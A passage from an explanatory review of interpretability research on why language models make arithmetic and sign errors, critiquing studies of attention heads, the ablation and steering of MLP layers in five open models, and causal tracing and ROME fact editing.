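The first contradiction affects the main claim, because there is no threshold at eight if one even-numbered head can repair the error. The third leaves it unclear which run supplied the correct activations. The last matters because slices of the attention block's output do not correspond to heads.

The amount of testing is also hard to reconcile with the computing time. Sandoval describes trying every combination of one to 16 heads among the even-numbered heads, and again among the odd-numbered ones, with 50 trials per combination. Each group has 65,535 combinations, for a total of about 6.6 million trials. Sandoval reports that all the experiments together took four to five hours, with one prompt processed at a time. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model would have had to produce more than 360 answers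 per second. If Sandoval tested only a sample of the combinations, the claim that any eight heads work is a generalisation from that sample.

Sandoval explains the threshold using features from a sparse autoencoder, saying that a correct comparison needs five of them and that each even-numbered head contributes to two or three. If one contributing head were enough to activate a feature, four well-chosen heads would be enough for all five, because the first would cover at least two features and three more could cover the rest. Sets of seven heads could not then always fail. The explanation could work if each feature needed contributions from several heads, but Sandoval gives no measurements showing this.

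The split between even- and odd-numbered heads would also be an unlikely coincidence. Reordering a layer's heads together with their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged, so a head's number doesn't affect what it can learn. If 16 of the 32 heads compared numbers, the chance that they would all be even-numbered or all odd-numbered would be about 1 in 300 million, so an artefact of the code is a more likely explanation.

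Another of Sandoval's results shows signs of such an artefact. When Sandoval copied the whole residual stream from the correct run after a late layer, the model produced strings such as "://://". Sandoval attributes this to incompatible representations. But if the two prompts have the same length and the copy covers every position, the later layers receive exactly what they received in the correct run and should produce the same answer. The incoherent text suggests that positions were misaligned or that a hook kept overwriting activations during generation. The prompts differ in length, and Sandoval copied only the positions they had in common, so the extra "Q:" may have misaligned them.

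Sandoval also describes an earlier study in which researchers proposed a different cause. They found that neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses responded to the question, and that suppressing these neurons reduced the error rate by 21%. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 in a Bible, which might lead a model to treat 9.11 as the larger number. This partial effect does not rule out a role for attention heads. A replication could test both explanations on the same cases.

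A replication would need hundreds of number pairs that the model gets wrong in one format and right in another, with some held out and each pair counted once. The numbers should vary in their digits and order. It would also have to align the two prompts token by token and place the hook before the output projection. Trying sets of eight heads drawn at random from all 32, including mixtures of even and odd ones, would show whether the numbering matters. Measuring the logit difference would show whether the effect grows gradually with each added head or jumps at eight.

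A follow-up study would also need to test what the copied activations carry, for example by copying them from a correct run about 8.7 and 8.12 into the run about 9.8 and 9.11. If the model then answered 9.8, the activations would seem to carry a general way of comparing decimals. If it answered 8.7, they would be carrying the other question's answer. Applying the same intervention to pairs the model already gets right would measure how many new errors it causes. These tests are feasible because the model is openly available and Sandoval lists a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory as the minimum. Sandoval provides code, but the links to the saved activations still contain the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME".

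### How the claims compare

| Heads | Random heads as a control | Cases not used to choose the heads | Other kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying false examples (Halawi and colleagues) | one set, little effect | 14 tasks, gap narrowed | weaker with half of the labels wrong |
| Memory and context (Jin and colleagues) | none for pruning | other subjects, effect varied widely | modest gains on real questions |
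| False counts (*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*) | same layers, little effect | none described for counting | large effect on false colours |
| Driving heads (Jiang and colleagues) | five sets from any layer, little effect | 500 questions, errors reduced | attributes, relations and a second benchmark |
| Content-sensitive heads (*Reasoning as Pattern Matching*) | five sets from any layer, smaller effect | none | new problems, but with newly chosen heads |
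| Even-numbered heads (Sandoval) | odd-numbered heads from the same layer, no effect reported | one further error, not repaired | none |

The claims about driving heads and heads that copy false examples have the best support, because both passed a comparison with random heads on held-out cases. Jiang and colleagues' result is the stronger of the two because it holds in five models and doesn't rest on zeroing alone, since they chose the heads by patching. The repairs of false counts are larger and have a control better matched by layer, but they lack a held-out test on counting. None of these studies reports comparing its chosen heads with random heads from the same layers on held-out cases, although this would take only a few extra runs.

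## One investigation in full, on sign errors in mathematics

The wrong minus sign in Qwen's determinant is one of 3,253 cases that Agarwal and colleagues collected from five open models. They studied only this kind of mistake and used the same procedure for every model, from collection to intervention. They could tell where each model selects a sign, and intervening there often changed the sign in four of the models. The fifth, Microsoft's Phi-4, rarely changed its answer.

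The models worked on two tasks. One was computing 4×4 determinants with whole-number entries from −5 to 5. The other was integration by parts, a rule from calculus that replaces one integral with a product minus another integral:

∫u dv = uv − ∫v du

Applying the rule twice produces a minus sign inside parentheses that already have a minus sign in front. For example, −2(xeˣ − eˣ) should expand to −2xeˣ + 2eˣ, but a typical sign error gives −2xeˣ − 2eˣ.

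More accurate models needed more problems to produce enough errors. Google's Gemma-3-27B solved 88% of its 4,050 determinants, while Qwen solved 20% of its 675. The final collection has 1,528 errors and 1,725 correct signs for comparison. Of these cases, 1,000 are in the discovery batch and 2,253 are held out. Wrong minus signs outnumber wrong plus signs by 1,037 to 491, although cases were selected regardless of which sign the model wrote.

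### When the wrong sign takes the lead

Agarwal and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer and found the layer where the sign the model wrote had its largest lead over the other sign. This peak fell in the last quarter of the layers for 72% to 97% of the determinant errors, depending on the model, and for 70% to 100% of the integration errors.

Correct signs also peaked late, except in Gemma's determinants, where only 36% did. The signs of simple subtractions, which were all correct, also peaked late in four of the models. The timing shows when a model settles on a sign but does not distinguish wrong signs from right ones.

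An early peak can be misleading, as in the Qwen cases where the lead came from the preceding token and soon collapsed. The researchers therefore also looked for the layer after which the lead stays positive. The lead both peaked and settled before the last quarter of the layers in only 26 of 703 determinant errors.

Those 703 errors are about two-thirds of the 1,080 determinant errors, because the researchers left out any case in which the written sign led by less than 2 logits at the end, including some in which the right sign was ahead. Among the held-out determinant errors, the wrong sign led in the replay in only 66 of Gemma's 126 cases, compared with 145 of the 146 tested in Phi-4. A replay should rank the written sign first again. Something may have differed between the two runs, such as the numerical precision, or the researchers may have scored a different token from the one the model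 wrote, since vocabularies often contain minus signs both with and without a leading space.

### Stamps and amplifiers

Direct logit attribution pointed to a few late MLP layers in most models. To see what those layers did, Agarwal and colleagues compared cases where the model wrote a minus with cases where it wrote a plus. In Qwen's determinant errors, layer 75 favoured minus by 1.74 logits when the model wrote minus and by 0.72 when it wrote plus. They call this kind of layer a stamp, because it always favours the same sign. Layer 79 in Llama-3.3-70B is what they call an amplifier, a layer that strengthens whichever sign the model is about to write. It favoured minus by 1.13 logits when the model wrote minus and plus by 2.99 when it wrote plus.

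Most of these layers had the same effect when the model answered correctly. Qwen's layer 75 also pushed the output toward a minus in problems where the model correctly wrote a plus, but layer 77 counteracted it more strongly. On this account, Qwen writes a wrong minus when nothing counteracts its default bias toward a minus strongly enough.

Every stamp the researchers found pushed towards minus. They suggest that this preference comes from written mathematics, where people write "−67" but rarely "+67". They have not measured this in any training text, but it is consistent with layer 78 already behaving as a minus stamp in Qwen before chat training. In the chat version, the layer pushed about 40% to 60% harder.

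### Heads on which attribution and ablation disagree

The next step was to zero single attention heads. Agarwal and colleagues report that this lowered the wrong sign's lead by at most 0.46 logits and conclude that no single head carries the error. Several heads had very different scores under attribution and ablation:

| Head | Task | Credit from attribution | Change in the lead after ablation |
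|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 36.33 | determinants | +2.89 | −0.46, then +0.01 in a second run |
| Phi-4, 36.33 | integration | +3.99 | −0.23, then −0.04 in a second run |
| Gemma, 60.5 | integration | about 0 | −1.01 in discovery, −0.45 held out |
| Gemma, 60.4 | integration | −0.01 | +1.36 in discovery, +0.51 held out |
| Qwen, 77.44 | determinants | +0.36 | −0.17 |

In Phi-4, head 36.33 had a higher attribution score than any MLP layer, but removing it did almost nothing. Gemma's two heads had almost no direct effect on the logits, but they changed the output of later MLP layers. Someone ranking heads by attribution would have put Phi-4's head first and dismissed Gemma's. The table also shows that the lead dropped by 1.01 for head 60.5 on the discovery cases, more than the fall of 0.46.

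In a further test on Gemma, the researchers zeroed all the candidate heads that favoured the wrong sign together. Across all held-out integration errors, this reduced the wrong sign's lead by 0.80 logits, nearly as much as the 0.91 from ablating five MLP layers. The researchers argue that the MLP layers matter much more, but they base this on a reduction of 1.73 logits that covers only cases where the lead started at 2 or above.

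The researchers also tested few heads, between 5 and 12 per model and task, while Llama has 5,120. They chose these heads by an attribution ranking of the last 13 layers and zeroed them only at the token before the sign. The result is good evidence that none of these late heads produces the wrong sign on its own. But an earlier head could have passed on the wrong column number, or the model could have tracked the alternating signs incorrectly many tokens before.

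### Ablating five layers together

Agarwal and colleagues then ablated MLP layers, singly and in sets of five, and compared each set with 40 random sets of five layers. On the held-out determinant errors, the joint ablations had these effects:

| Model | Change in the lead, chosen layers | Average change, random layers | Changed signs, chosen layers | Changed signs, random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
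| Llama | −4.25 | −0.67 | 41 of 192 | 11.5 |
| Qwen | −2.52 | −0.42 | 24 of 147 | 2.1 |
| Gemma | −1.24 | +0.49 | 22 of 126 | 5.5 |
| Mistral-Small | −0.32 | −0.23 | 11 of 142 | 4.0 |
| Phi-4 | −0.19 | −2.70 | 2 of 150 | 3.4 |

In Llama and Qwen, the chosen layers lowered the lead more than any of the 40 random sets did. The largest effect was on Llama's integration errors, where the lead fell from 14.61 to 7.52 logits. Only one of those 21 errors changed sign, because the remaining lead was large. In Phi-4, five random layers lowered the lead far more than the chosen five did.

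Ablating layers one at a time had weak effects and ablating them together had a strong one, which the researchers interpret as redundancy, with the other layers compensating for the loss of one. But much of the joint effect is just the sum of the separate effects. On integration errors, ablating Llama's layer 79 alone lowered the lead by 3.46 and ablating layer 78 alone lowered it by 2.62. These add up to 6.08, compared with a joint effect of 7.09. On determinants, Qwen's two strongest layers lowered the lead by 0.46 and 0.42. The other three layers can each have lowered it by at most 0.42, so the five separate effects add up to at most 2.14, not much less than the joint effect of 2.52.

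The paper describes this ablation in two incompatible ways. According to one appendix, it removes only the part of each layer's output that lies along a "sign direction"; according to another, it replaces the whole output with a mean. The reported numbers fit the second description better. In a separate experiment, removing the sign direction from Llama's layer 79 reduced the lead on held-out determinant errors by 0.86, while the ablation table shows a reduction of 1.79 for the same layer. If the ablation did use means, the results also depend on which inputs the means came from.

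### Subtracting the sign direction

Agarwal and colleagues built the sign direction from the model's weights, without comparing right and wrong answers. They subtracted the plus sign's unembedding vector from the minus sign's, multiplied each entry by the constant that the final normalisation applies to that entry, and scaled the result to length one. A layer that writes along this direction raises the minus sign's logit relative to the plus sign's.

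If h is the output of an MLP layer and v the sign direction, the intervention is

h′ = h − α(h·v)v,

where α is 1, 2 or 3. Suppose a layer writes 2 along v. A dose of 1 leaves 0, a dose of 2 leaves −2, and a dose of 3 leaves −4. Only a dose of 1 is a removal. A dose of 3 makes the layer push twice as hard for the opposite sign.

The researchers applied the subtraction to two late layers at once, at the token before the sign. At a dose of 3, with both batches combined, it had these effects:

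| Model and task | Wrong minus changed | Average change in its lead | Wrong plus changed | Correct minus broken | Correct plus broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, determinants | 33 of 84 | −6.2 | 2 of 131 | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
| Qwen, determinants | 11 of 39 | −7.8 | 0 of 104 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |
| Llama, determinants | 42 of 121 | −4.5 | 29 of 68 | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
| Mistral-Small, determinants | 62 of 185 | −0.7 | 21 of 38 | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
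| Phi-4, determinants | 6 of 173 | −8.8 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |
| Gemma, integration | 33 of 61 | −6.3 | 0 of 79 | 64 of 175 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen, integration | 13 of 35 | −7.4 | no cases | 0 of 50 | no cases |
| Llama, integration | 21 of 26 | −17.9 | 0 of 13 | 24 of 24 | 0 of 46 |
| Mistral-Small, integration | 69 of 91 | −6.8 | 2 of 11 | 86 of 114 | 79 of 85 |
| Phi-4, integration | 4 of 108 | −14.9 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 130 | 0 of 66 |

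All 33 changes in Gemma's determinants were repairs, as were 67 of the 69 in Mistral-Small's integrals. In the other two, the right sign already led in the replay and the subtraction put the wrong one ahead. The same happened in nine of Llama's 42 changes.

Subtracting a random direction in the same amount changed only 1 of the 923 wrong minus signs. This rules out that any disturbance of that size would change the sign, but it is a weak control. Llama's residual stream has 8,192 entries, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.01 with the sign direction, and its direct effect on the lead is about a hundredth as large. Layer 79 is also Llama's last layer, so whatever the researchers subtract there affects the logits directly.

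The lower doses are better evidence of what caused the errors. On Llama's held-out determinant errors, counting wrong minus and wrong plus signs together, a dose of 1 changed 14 signs, a dose of 2 changed 32 and a dose of 3 changed 71. Most of the changes therefore required reversing the two layers' contribution, not just removing it.

The table also leaves out many of Qwen's errors. The researchers excluded cases whose lead peaked in the first few layers, reasoning that these had no late mechanism to test. This removed 63 of Qwen's 102 wrong minus signs in determinants, including the one that turned 83 into 323. But their own analysis had found that Qwen's early peaks were artefacts and that the model determined these signs late, so the cases should have been included in the test.

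### A direction for "minus", not for "wrong"

In Llama's determinants, subtracting the direction at the dose that changed 35% of the wrong minus signs also broke 95% of the correct ones (131 of 138), but none of the 72 correct plus signs. If the direction represented being wrong, subtracting it would have repaired errors and left correct answers alone. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it represents "this answer is minus", with no part that separates a correct minus from a wrong one.

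The direction could hardly have done anything else, given how they built it, because the calculation doesn't take correctness into account. The test on correct answers is still essential, because a reader who looked only at the errors would see a third of Llama's wrong minus signs disappear and might conclude that the direction caused the mistake. Ablating the direction would be harmful as a repair, since it fixed 62 of Llama's wrong signs and broke 131 correct ones.

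The subtraction turned 29 of Llama's 68 wrong plus signs into minus signs, which a method that only removes "minus" should not do. This can happen under the formula because if a layer writes −2 along the direction, favouring a plus, a dose of 3 changes it to +4, favouring a minus. The same reversal should have pushed the correct plus signs towards minus too. They may have stayed plus because their leads were larger, in which case the 0 of 72 result reflects those leads as well as the content of the direction.

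The researchers used patching to look in the same layers for something specific to errors. They replaced the output of Llama's layer 79 in error runs with its average over correct runs, which flipped 27 of 189 signs. Most of this apparent repair came from the correct runs having a different mixture of plus and minus signs. When they averaged only over correct runs with the same written sign, the patch repaired 8 of 189, and at layer 77 it repaired none.

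They also tried to cause errors in correct answers, but copying activations hardly supports their claim that the error signal can be written into those answers. Copying average activations from error runs broke none of Llama's 130 correct determinant signs, and in a check of Qwen's layer 79 it broke 1 of 123 correct minus signs. The 79 breakages they cite for Mistral-Small came from subtracting the sign direction instead.

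### Why Phi-4 hardly changed

All of Phi-4's integration errors peaked in the last quarter of the network, as did 97% of its determinant errors, the highest share of any model. But a dose of 3 changed only 6 of 173 wrong minus signs in determinants and 4 of 108 in integrals. Agarwal and colleagues had seen this in the discovery batch and predicted it for the held-out batch.

The size of the lead is part of their explanation. On the discovery cases, the wrong sign in Phi-4's determinants typically led by 17.8 logits. In most other models it led by 5.5 to 7.5, and in Mistral-Small by 0.5 to 3. The subtraction cut Phi-4's lead by about 40% in determinants and half in integrals, which still left the wrong sign far ahead. The only two signs that changed in the discovery batch had started with the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75.

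Phi-4's lead in determinants fell by 8.8 logits on average, more than in any other model. Mistral-Small's fell by only 0.7, yet 62 of its 185 signs changed. Phi-4 therefore differs from the other models mainly in how far it started from a tie.

The other part of the explanation is that many layers contribute. Fifteen late MLP layers favoured the wrong sign in Phi-4's determinants, and the two that the researchers edited supplied only 19% of the total push from MLP layers. Replacing the outputs of all fifteen with means lowered the lead by just 1.34 logits. The researchers take this as evidence that the sign does not depend on those layers alone, but the choice of means could also explain the small drop. Phi-4 wrote a minus in 88% of its errors, so if the means came from similar cases, they would have kept most of the push towards minus. Attention may also contribute. When the researchers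 combined a dose of 1 with zeroing some of the attention, the lead fell by 6.7 logits in determinants and 7.1 in integrals, though no sign changed.

A much higher dose of 12, at layer 39 alone, changed Phi-4's answer in 29 of 40 integration errors, but it lowered the lead by 31.3 logits on average, more than the lead had been in any of those cases. The researchers also tried a dose calculated for each case from its lead and its response to smaller doses. This changed the answer in only 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors.

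The claim in the title *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* depends on how localization is defined. The paper measures it as the share of errors that peak in the last quarter of the network. This measure reflects how late the sign is determined in Phi-4, not how few parts of the network are involved. More layers are involved in Phi-4 than in the other models, so a stricter definition based on layer count would have made it the least localized of the five and its resistance to steering less surprising.

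The researchers also propose that subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers, but their table doesn't support this. Subtraction changed a larger share of wrong minus signs in Llama, whose layer 79 is the clearest amplifier in the study, than in Qwen, which has the clearest stamp.

### The registered predictions

Before scoring each model's held-out cases, Agarwal and colleagues recorded six predictions for it, most with a numerical threshold. For example, they predicted a late peak, a positive contribution from the chosen layers and a particular response to each intervention. Of the 29 predictions with a threshold, 23 passed. They added one of the 23, Llama's response to the subtraction, after fixing the plan, and they label it exploratory. Without it, 22 of 28 passed.

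Four of the six failures were narrow misses in Gemma, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of why. According to its appendix on the predictions, the plan named layers 55 and 58, and the held-out data later pointed to layers 58 and 60. According to other parts of the paper, the researchers fixed layers 58 and 60 in advance from the discovery data. The 33 repairs among Gemma's 84 determinant errors come from layers 58 and 60. If the held-out data influenced the choice of layers, the held-out half of this result is not an independent test.

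Almost all the results come from replay, so they do not show whether the model would go on to reach a correct answer. They also pool several mistakes that may have different causes, such as losing the alternating pattern of signs and failing to resolve a double negative.

### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Researchers had already found a gap between locating and changing in work on factual knowledge. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, the method behind the experiments with noise described earlier. It uses three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

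1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the vectors of "The Space Needle" makes "Seattle" much less probable.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but one activation returns to its value from the clean run.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. MLP layers accounted for most of the effect at that token, so Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers store facts about the subject.

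They tested this by changing the weights of one such layer, using a method they called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the layer's output matrix W as a memory that turns a key, the neuron activations for the subject, into a value that helps the model recall the fact. In a simplified version where the key k has length one and the desired value is r, the edit is

W′ = W + (r − Wk)kᵀ.

The new matrix maps k to r, and any key at right angles to k gives the same output as before. The full method also accounts for which keys are common in ordinary text. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm the location.

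Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the two results agree fact by fact. They took 652 facts that the 28-layer GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at each layer and then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

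rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

If tracing shows where to edit, the score should be higher at layers with a large effect for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

There was little variation in these figures for tracing to explain, because the average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most informative when the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with a noised subject, which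 is the task most like tracing.

The result is partly consistent with what Meng and colleagues had claimed. They had suggested that any of the middle layers could store a given fact, so they had no reason to expect the best layer to differ from fact to fact. But editing also worked at layers 1 and 25, far outside the middle range. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact during a run, but not where an edit can insert a new one.

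Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, based on the dormant pathways that a swap along a direction can open. Let x be the activations of an MLP layer's neurons, and W the weights that map them to the layer's output. Subtracting (v·x)v from x changes the output by −(v·x)Wv, and changing the weights from W to W − (Wv)vᵀ has the same effect. An edit like ROME's therefore closely resembles an intervention along one direction. In GPT-2 XL, they found a direction that approximated each edit, in layers across much of the middle of the network. When they removed the part of the direction that W maps to zero, the effect practically vanished. An edit can thus open a new route through a layer that never stored the fact.

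A successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored if edits can also succeed in other places. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by searching for the best possible edit at a given set of locations in a language model. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could change the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model.

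The sign study differs from this work in that location mattered within each model, since subtracting the sign direction at the middle layers changed almost no signs. However, the subtraction removes a multiple of what a layer writes along the direction, and the middle layers write very little along it. A stricter comparison would have used the amount measured at the late layers when subtracting at the middle layers.

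Later studies have looked for ways to predict which interventions will work. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes training models on people's corrections to an AI agent. In a Qwen model, training only the layers picked out by a causal test adjusted 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. The model needed slightly more human correction than after ordinary training, at 0.225 against 0.205 on the study's scale, but it lost less of its earlier ability. But across five families of models, the depth at which the causal effect peaked did not predict where such training would succeed.

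*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that readouts of where a model represents a fact add little to forecasts of what steering will do. The model's response to a small dose of steering predicts the effects of larger doses much better. On facts not used in the fitting, the forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83 in three models.
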